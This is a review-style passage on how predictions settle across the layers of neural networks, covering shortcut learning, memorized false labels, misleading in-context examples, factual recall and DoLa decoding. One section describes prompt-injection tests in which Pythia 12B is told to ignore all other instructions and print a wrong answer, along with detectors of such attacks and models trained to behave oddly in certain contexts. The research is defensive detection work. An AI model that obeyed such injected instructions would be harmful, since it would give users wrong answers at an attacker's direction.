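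A shortcut in the training data can make decisions settle earlier. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained VGG16 on handwritten Japanese characters, once normally and once with a small white patch whose position revealed the class. Adding the patch lowered the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches had learned to find the patch, and its accuracy on normal characters was about 8%, slightly worse than guessing among the ten classes.

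Murali and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays can rely on the drain instead. When every patient with the condition had a drain, the mean depth was 53, compared with 75 when none did. The network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and 74% of the time if not. The answers that settled earliest were often right because of the drain, which an untreated patient would not have. Murali and colleagues therefore treat early settling on a task that is hard for experts as a warning sign.

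### Language models and tables

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger models and other kinds of task, but left this for others to test. Belrose and colleagues tested one of them, the link between depth and time of learning, in the Pythia 12B experiment that compared the tuned lens with the logit lens. The table gives the rank correlation between the two numbers on all eleven tasks, with the time of learning taken from 143 evenly spaced saved copies of the model:

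| Task | What the model has to judge | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
| LogiQA | Logic problems | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
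| PiQA | Everyday physical problems | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
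| WinoGrande | Which noun a gap in a sentence refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |

With the tuned lens, all eleven correlations are positive. With the logit lens, the correlations for QNLI and QQP are negative, so a researcher who used only that lens on those two tasks would have reported that the finding from image classifiers doesn't carry over to language. The two lenses roughly agree on most of the other tasks, and the logit lens gives the higher correlation on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. It would be hard to know in advance which tasks the logit lens can be trusted on.

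We can't tell from the table alone which lens is right. Belrose and colleagues used the correlation to test whether prediction depth measures difficulty, so preferring the tuned lens for its higher correlations assumes the relationship they were testing for. The better reason to trust the tuned lens here is separate evidence that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens. On a task with two possible answers, such a bias could easily determine which one appears to be ahead.

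The accuracy column raises another doubt. On LogiQA, which has four options per question, the model did worse than guessing, yet the correlation was still 0.498. Both of the correlated measures record when an answer becomes fixed, whether or not it is correct. If a model prefers option A, its answers to the questions where this preference wins easily might become fixed early in training and also settle in early layers. The correlation would then be positive even if the model found no question easy in the usual sense.

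Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, applied the same settling rule to TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table after seeing some labelled rows. Across 272 datasets, about 72% of predictions reached their final class early and kept it. Predictions settled later on average in datasets where the model was less accurate. The rows whose predicted class changed most often across the layers tended to lie closer to a row of another class than to any other row of their own.

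So the link between difficulty and late settling holds well outside images. But Gong and colleagues also found that after early predictions had settled, the hidden states kept changing substantially, with a pronounced reorganization near the output, so the model was still processing the row well after the class was fixed.

Hard inputs do not get more computation than easy ones, because every input passes through every layer. They could still involve more complex interactions inside the network, and *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) tested this in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The order of the interactions had almost no rank correlation with the difficulty of the image, at most 0.02 in either network. Hard images may therefore settle later without more complex processing.

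### Whether late layers store the memorized labels

Baldock and colleagues thought their results fit an earlier claim that early layers generalize while later layers memorize. That claim concerns where the network stores a false label, whereas prediction depth measures where the label becomes readable. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim by changing the weights of image classifiers trained on data in which 10% of the labels were false.

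One experiment reset the weights of a single layer to an earlier point in training. The networks had learned few of the false labels before epoch 30 of 50, so if the last layers stored those labels, resetting those layers to before epoch 30 should have erased them, but it had little effect.

In another experiment, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must have held enough information to recover the labels. If the false labels don't come back, the result is inconclusive, because the layer may have stored them or the retraining may just have found a different solution.

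Maini and colleagues then switched off individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers, until the network's answer for an image changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and in both cases they were scattered over several layers. The network seems to memorize in small groups of neurons rather than in particular layers.

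These results are compatible with the late settling found with the probes. A nearest-neighbour probe outputs the false label only once that label is the most common among the neighbours. Earlier layers may already have moved the image most of the way towards the false class while the probe still outputs the true label.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, observed this kind of gradual movement in language models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. The hidden states of mislabelled examples drifted from their true class towards the false one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of a model trained on correct labels stopped the drift on every task, while replacing the top six did so on only a few. Early layers mattered more to memorization overall, especially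 on tasks where the model generalized poorly. Later layers played a larger part on the easier tasks, where it generalized well.

Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models where they already knew the location of the memorization. They let training on the mislabelled task change only two layers of a model, then tried to identify those layers. Swapping or retraining layers almost always succeeded. Probes trained to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones ranked one of the two layers first only a little over 60% of the time. In this test, probing the hidden states was therefore a much less reliable way to locate memorization than changing the weights.

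Some of the apparent concentration of memorization in late layers may have accumulated from earlier layers. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) studied image networks trained without labels. They compared networks that had trained on an image with networks that hadn't, and scored each layer by how much more similarly the first group represented altered versions of that image. In a small ResNet, the score rose from 0.09 at the first layer to 0.31 at the last, but each layer's score includes the effect of all the layers before it. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's score, they found that every convolutional layer added about 0.03.

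## False examples in the prompt: right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

An image classifier trained on false labels groups a mislabelled bird with other birds in its earlier layers and reaches the false label only in later ones. A similar order can appear when a language model picks up false labels from worked examples in its prompt, without being trained on them. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that answers decoded from the middle layers were often more accurate than the final answer, which tended to follow the false labels.

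A typical prompt in their experiments lists film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with a review for the model to label. In one version every label is correct. In the other, the labels are swapped, so every good review is "Negative" and every bad one "Positive". With more than two classes, each class takes another's name. The researchers used 14 datasets on sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topic, plus a toy task. They tested 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters, with up to 40 examples per prompt.

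Many of the detailed results come from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. With 40 examples, swapping the labels lowered its accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and swapping half of the labels lowered it by 12. GPT-J was copying the pattern and not just making random errors, because on tasks with more than two classes, 40 examples roughly doubled how often it chose the particular wrong label that fit their pattern.

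Models often favour one label whatever the input. To correct for this, the researchers counted an answer on a two-class task as right if the correct label's probability was higher than that label's median over the dataset. A middle layer can therefore score well even if its top-ranked token isn't a label. So the results show how well each layer separates the classes, which is related to, but not the same as, the depth at which the decision settles.

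### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and swapped labels. After that, it kept rising with true labels but fell with swapped ones. The critical layer is the first at which this accuracy gap reaches at least half its final value. In GPT-J, this was layer 13 or 14, halfway through the network, on all but two datasets. It was around layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B, both of which have 32 layers.

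To test whether the late layers do the damage, the researchers removed everything after a chosen layer, which amounts to exiting early. They also removed only the attention heads after that layer, or only the MLPs. The table gives average accuracy with swapped labels over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Removed after layer | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late MLPs |
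|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, exiting early recovered about 10 points when the labels were false and lost only 1.5 when they were true. The gain was under 3 points in GPT2-XL and under 1 in GPT-NeoX, which is within the error.

Counting datasets makes the effect look more general. Early exit at a suitable layer beat the full model on all 16 tasks plotted for Llama 2 7B, 15 of 16 for GPT-J and 11 or 12 of 16 for each of the four Pythia models. But random guessing can also beat the full model. On a two-class task, a model whose answers always matched the swapped labels would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. The count for Pythia 6.9B comes from exiting after layer 5, before its critical layer, when the model may have had very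 little information about the task.

### Late attention heads copy the false labels

The GPT-J row is good evidence that attention matters most in that model. Removing the late attention heads recovered nearly as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs recovered almost nothing. The pattern is weaker in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX removing the heads didn't help at all.

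Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head promotes B when A comes up again. They suspected that some late heads do the same with categories. Suppose the false examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model now has to label "beet". A false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and promotes "sport".

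Using only the toy task, they scored every head in GPT-J by how much more attention it paid to the labels of same-class examples than to other labels, then picked the top five, about 1% of the total. Setting the outputs of these five to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 other datasets, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while the difference averaged −0.04 for random heads.

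So a few heads found on one artificial task contribute to the same error on many real ones. But removing them left most of the gap, and reduced it by just 15% when only half of the labels were false. Zeroing a head also puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which could hide part of the effect.

### Replications, weak cases and newer models

The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on these models with the tuned lens. In BLOOM 560M and GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, accuracy with false labels peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Belrose and colleagues place the peak "around 0.4-0.45". This may mean 40 to 45% of the way through the network. It could also be the accuracy itself, which would be plausible but not far above chance, since guessing on the three-class task they plot would score 0.33.

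*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop on eight classification tasks. Its curves for all eight come from a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to give good answers in its middle layers, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

The effect depends on the prompt as well as the model. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 ways of wording the film review task. Accuracy rose and then fell with ten of them but not with four others, and with one it was poor even when the labels were true. They also found that early exit at the critical layer often improved accuracy with true labels, so a late drop isn't specific to false labels.

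False examples don't always lower final accuracy much, so on some tasks there is little harm to trace to the late layers. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples with swapped labels and looked only at its final answers. Accuracy on film reviews was 47%, down from 90% without examples. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was only 2 points lower than without examples. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it was 31 points higher, presumably because even false examples taught the model something about the task.

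Current models still follow false examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions, each preceded by examples of a false scientific rule and a hint that the rule is, say, somebody's personal theory. Among replies that matched either the real or the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In the Qwen3 base models, deleting the examples raised the share of real answers by 30 points on average, while deleting the statement of the rule raised it by less than 8. Long reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the error. DeepSeek-R1 also adopts false labels for film reviews, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Its reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong, and shorter when all of them were.

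These results concern only final answers, so they don't show whether the middle layers of such models do better. Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and found MLP neurons that favoured the false answer, mostly in the last three layers. But they searched only the last twelve layers, so they would have missed any earlier neurons. Resetting the top 50 neurons to the values they had without the examples moved the model slightly towards the real answer.

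### Whether the model knew the answer

Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given false examples represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. On this reading, the middle layers have the right answer and the late layers discard it. But perhaps the middle layers have not yet incorporated the examples. Their answer would then be roughly the model's output without examples, and the late layers would be adding information that happens to be false.

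Some evidence favours this alternative. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J using examples with true labels. They found that in the early layers, information flows mostly from the text of each example to its label, and that the position where the model answers draws on those labels mainly in the middle and deep layers. Labels therefore normally reach the answer position late, and a model needn't be overruling itself when they do.

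A test with meaningless labels supports the same conclusion. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early exit no longer did better than guessing. A model can learn what "A" stands for only from the examples, but it has learned what "Positive" means before seeing them. The good middle-layer answers on film reviews therefore seem to depend on this prior knowledge, which may even include the test items. Wynn and colleagues found that their models often did as well without examples as with true ones, and they attribute this to memorized datasets.

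The alternative doesn't fit GPT-J completely, however. If the examples had no influence by layer 16, true and swapped labels would give the same accuracy there. Early exit gave 64.0% with true labels and 47.7% with swapped ones. That gap of 16 points is more than half of the final 28, so the false labels had already had much of their effect. With swapped labels, GPT-J was more accurate at layer 16 than at the end, but "right in the middle layers" overstates how accurate it was.

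The logit lens may also fail to show influence that the examples already have. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which carry the task shown by a set of examples and can make a model perform it when added to a hidden state. They worked best when added a median of 12 layers before the answer became readable through the logit lens. So identical readings with true and false labels don't prove that the examples have had no effect at that layer.

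*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the most striking apparent case of a model dropping an answer. The prompt gave Llama 3.2 1B eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" nearly 100% of the time, and by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overwrites it.

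But every test item in this measurement was a dog. A lens biased toward "dog" over "cat" at those layers for any input would also score 100%. The comparison prompts had balanced labels, and accuracy there fell from about 100% to 49%, as one would expect if the middle-layer score was inflated. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for bias in the lens. It does so for the difference between their scores, but the claim that the model had the answer depends on the 100% score itself. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would be a simple check.

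The patching experiments in the same paper are more convincing, and they support neither simple explanation. In Pythia 1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three of the 16 layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 that the balanced prompt gives. Replacing the output of layer 7 alone recovered nearly half of the difference. The misleading labels therefore start to take effect around the middle of the network, well before the last layers.

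Cutting off the examples at different depths could separate the two readings. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for translation by blocking all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. If a model still makes the same error when the block starts at layer 14, the false labels had already affected its computation before that layer. Removing all late heads from GPT-J was a cruder version of this test, since it also blocked late attention to the question. The test would also need to track individual questions, because average accuracy doesn't show how many answers were right in the middle layers and wrong at the end.

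### Exiting early to limit the harm

Early exit could be useful whichever reading is right, as long as we can choose when to stop without knowing whether the examples are true. Wynn and colleagues use a confidence threshold, as CALM does, but in their method the model answers without the examples if no layer reaches the threshold.

They choose the threshold on a calibration set, using the quantity

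extra loss = loss with the examples − loss without them

The extra loss from the examples is positive when they hurt and negative when they help. The user sets a limit on the average extra loss, such as 0.05, and a statistical procedure picks a threshold that keeps the average below that limit with high probability. In tests on four Llama models and eight tasks, with half of the prompts containing false labels, the average stayed within the limit.

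The guarantee covers the average loss over a mix of prompts like those in the calibration set. Helpful examples can offset harmful ones, so the loss on prompts with false labels alone can still exceed the limit. Wynn and colleagues also had to forbid exits before layer 16 of 32 because the models were often confident but wrong in those earlier layers, which suggests that early answers are not generally the honest ones.

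### Spotting injected instructions

Besides false examples, misleading context can include a user's mistaken opinion or a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Belrose and colleagues reasoned that prompt injections might produce unusual prediction trajectories. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

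For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer. They passed these numbers to two standard outlier detectors fitted only on normal prompts, with no attacks included. As a baseline, they measured how far each prompt's hidden state at one middle layer was from those of normal prompts.

The scores below are the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each lens, the table gives the better of the two detectors:

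| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | One middle layer | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
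| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned-lens trajectory did very well on five tasks, but the single-layer baseline did just as well on all five. The baseline also tied on ARC-Easy and did better on MC TACO and SciQ, so the trajectory was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge. This isn't quite a fair test of whether depth carries information, because the baseline uses thousands of numbers from its one layer, while the trajectory reduces each layer to a few. Still, most of these attacks could be detected without knowing how the answer developed across layers.

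Pettyjohn and colleagues reran the trajectory test on newer models. The logit lens averaged at least 0.995 on the five easy tasks, so the tuned lens's large advantage on those tasks seems to be specific to Pythia. Every lens was still weak on the science and logic questions, although at 70 billion parameters the team's trained lens detected attacks on those questions that the logit lens missed.

Other detectors also find the signal in the middle layers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) got the best results from the hidden state at layer 14 of 32. *PIShield* (2025) trains a linear classifier on one layer, and found layers that worked well in every instruction-tuned model it tried but none in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The final layer was never the best, perhaps because it specializes in predicting the next token.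 *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores all layers together and caught every injected text instruction in four models. Even so, the signal was concentrated in roughly the middle third.

The research group EleutherAI built anomaly detectors that estimate the causal effect of a model's components, but its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none consistently beat methods that look only at activations. Results can also fail to carry over between models. The group trained both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave oddly in certain contexts, and its *MAD Research Update 2* reports that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama, where the hidden states for normal and odd contexts lay closer together.

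## Facts: recall, rules of thumb and guesses

A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it stored the fact during training, because the name sounds Swedish, or by luck. Researchers have looked closely at what happens inside the network when a model completes a fact, but little of this work measures the depth at which the answer settles. The studies that come closest sort answers by whether they are right rather than by how the model reached them.

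### The standard account of factual recall

Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL looks up facts. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as the one about Lindgren and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it again with noise added to the subject's name, which makes "Sweden" less likely. This noisy run is repeated many times, restoring one saved state each time, to measure how far the probability of "Sweden" recovers. Suppose the probability is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.4 after restoring a particular state. Restoring that state recovers 0.3 of the lost 0.5, or 60%.

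The decisive states were the outputs of MLP sublayers in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these sublayers recall facts about the subject.

Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt, mainly by blocking attention between chosen positions. In their account, MLPs first add facts about Lindgren to the hidden state at her name. Information about the relation ("was born in") reaches the last position in the early layers. In the middle and upper layers, attention then extracts the matching fact from the name. Blocking attention to the name in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 60%.

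Both studies used only correct predictions and assumed that the model had recalled the fact in each case.

### PRISM: separating recall from guessing

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork*, checked this assumption on the 1,209 prompts behind Meng and colleagues' conclusion. The prompts come from the CounterFact dataset, and GPT-2 XL answers all of them correctly. On 510 of them, the model may have used a heuristic, or rule of thumb. In 335 of these cases the wording of the prompt was enough to suggest the answer, in 155 the name in it was, and in 20 both were. About 365 prompts concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact, and 172 of these are among the 510.

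They then built PRISM, a recipe for making a dataset in which each item shows one kind of prediction. It applies three criteria:

- *Fact completion.* The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model continues with the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace. "The" doesn't count.
- *Confidence.* The prediction is among the model's top three tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. A prediction that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.
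- *No heuristic.* The answer doesn't overlap with the subject's name, and neither the name nor the wording alone suggests it. To test the name, the researchers ask the model where it is common. To test the wording, they replace the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and see whether the same answer comes up.

For exact recall, the prediction must also be correct and the subject must be well known, judged by Wikipedia page views. For heuristics, the researchers invented the subjects, so the model can't have memorized anything about them. The examples in this table come from GPT-2 XL:

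| Scenario | Example | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

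The number of distinct facts is smaller than these counts. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall come from 191 facts, each phrased in several ways.

Saynova and colleagues repeated both earlier analyses on each scenario separately. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show how much the answer's probability fell when they blocked attention from the last position to the subject or to the other words:

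| Scenario | Where restoring a state helped most | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLPs, last token of the subject | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics | No clear place | Little or none | About 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of fact completion in roughly equal parts, the average showed that pattern too, although two thirds of the items didn't show it on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even if most of the answers aren't recalled. Causal tracing on the two Llama models supported these conclusions.

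The paper concludes that late MLPs at the last position are critical for both guesses and heuristics. The causal tracing results fit this conclusion for guesses, but they show no decisive place for heuristics, so that part of the conclusion rests on logit lens readings of what each MLP adds. The lack of a decisive place may reflect a limit of causal tracing. If the wording of a prompt is enough to produce "Canada", adding noise to the name hardly lowers the probability of "Canada", so restoring the original activations can hardly raise it.

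The groups also differ in more than the process behind the answer. Exact-recall answers are always correct and concern well-known subjects, while the guesses concern obscure ones. Saynova and colleagues found that their results depend on whether they look at high- or low-probability predictions within a group, so differences in confidence could explain some of the contrast between recall and guessing.

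Some evidence from newer models supports the role of middle MLPs. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found a band of MLP layers that is especially active when a model produces names, numbers and other factual tokens, and even more active when those tokens are correct. The band was at layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B, although both models have 32 layers.

### Why this doesn't give a settling depth

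Causal tracing finds the states that an answer depends on, while settling depth is measured only from the lens reading at the last position. The MLPs that matter for exact recall are at the end of the name, so a lens on the last position can't show what they have added until attention copies it there.

PRISM's results are compatible with recalled answers settling either earlier or later than guesses. Recalled answers may settle earlier, because attention delivers them in the middle and upper layers while guesses depend on the last few layers. But a guess could also settle early. If the model's default answer to any question about citizenship is "Canada", that word may lead from an early layer, and the late MLPs may only widen its lead.

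To link the two, someone would have to measure the settling depth of PRISM's own items, with one lens and the last-change rule. They would have to leave out many items, because PRISM includes predictions that rank second or third in the model's final output, and these never settle. They would also have to compare recalled and guessed answers with the same final probability and, ideally, the same answer word, since frequent words may settle early whatever the process. They could then test the measured settling layer by blocking attention to the subject from that layer onward. If a recalled "Sweden" has already arrived by then, the block should make little difference.

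### Right and wrong answers to the same fact

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, read trajectories directly. They wrote several prompts for each of many CounterFact facts, over 30,000 prompts in all, and selected facts that Llama 2 7B Chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

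This is a good design because it changes the wording while keeping the fact the same. In most failed runs, the right answer never ranked first. At the layer where it did best, it ranked first in 31% of failed runs, averaged over the types of fact, compared with 78% of successful ones. So in some failed runs, the right answer ranked first in a middle layer but not in later ones.

The two lenses give different results for when wrong answers appear. With the logit lens, right answers became readable first, and wrong ones only in the last two of the 32 layers. With the tuned lens, right answers emerged around layer 20, while wrong ones were visible earlier, in the Barrow example from the first layer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model starts guessing a wrong answer in the shallow layers and skips the usual step of extracting a fact.

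A simpler explanation is possible. They followed only the first token of each answer, which for the Barrow reply is presumably "not", a very common word. The tuned lens favours common tokens in early layers, so it could show "not" there even if the model wasn't speculating.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the output token's probability at every layer. With readings from both lenses, it was correct 87.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, 87.8% on the 13B version, 86.5% on OPT 6.7B and 82.2% on Pythia 6.9B. But its inputs included the final probability, so it may have learned little more than that confident answers tend to be right. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with a classifier that sees only that probability. They also split the examples at random, so the test set contained the same kinds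 of fact as the training set, and they didn't try the classifier on other data.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, held confidence roughly constant by using only trivia answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. They compared right and wrong answers using the logit lens and the last-change rule. In Mistral 7B, both kinds settled in about the last 15% of the layers, and their curves overlapped, so settling depth did not help identify errors among these high-confidence answers.

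This is the most direct test of the idea so far, but it doesn't test guessing. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model repeated when they sampled it again, which excludes answers picked by chance. They also used only the logit lens. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent: one table lists 1,366 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and another lists 1,630, on the same 22,267 questions. Still, the difference disappeared once confidence was high for both groups, which counts against the view that settling depth tells us anything beyond confidence.

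### DoLa: subtracting the early layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, tried to use the layers to correct errors. In LLaMA 7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the readings for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the upper layers, while those for function words and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. On this evidence, late settling marks a word that needs factual knowledge, even when the model gets it right.

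If facts arrive late, a word whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one should be more trustworthy than a word that was likely all along. DoLa therefore scores each token x by

score(x) = log(P_final(x) / P_early(x))

The early layer is the one, within a chosen range, whose distribution has the highest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final layer's. A token can be chosen only if its final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's, which excludes tokens whose probability rose between the two layers but is still very low.

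Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State. In this invented example, the probability of "Seattle" rises from 0.40 in the early layer to 0.50 in the final layer, while that of "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks "Seattle" because its final probability is higher. DoLa compares the ratios of final to early probability, which are 1.25 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", and picks "Olympia".

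Chuang and colleagues reported large gains on LLaMA models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of its score that the 7B model gave to true options rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models. They found that the original evaluation had added up the contrast scores as if they were log probabilities, without the softmax that would have made them so, which can favour answers for their length. Correcting this cut the 7B model's gain on that measure roughly in half. On most other models, there was almost nothing to gain:

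| Model | TruthfulQA, true option ranked first | TruthfulQA, share of score on true options | FACTOR, correct continuation of a news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
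| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

These are the best results for each model after a search over settings, so they are if anything generous to DoLa.

Da Silva and colleagues think the premise is wrong. In their readings, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through most of the network and then began to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer doesn't favour either answer.

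*PruneCD* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B. The early-layer distributions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output. If the unit is the nat, as seems likely, the maximum for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76. In that case, the early-layer distributions give nearly every token the same probability. Dividing the final probabilities by a constant doesn't change their ranking, which would explain why so many numbers in the table don't change.

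Researchers still use DoLa as a baseline. Huang and colleagues tried a variant on Llama 3 8B that subtracts a fraction of a late layer's logits. It removed 27 of 324 confident errors and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. According to *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa tends to concentrate confidence on a single answer, which helps when a question has only one correct option.

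### Detectors built on layer readings

Recent detectors use readings from many layers to predict whether an answer is wrong, without trying to change it. Most papers on them report the AUROC, as in the prompt-injection table. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

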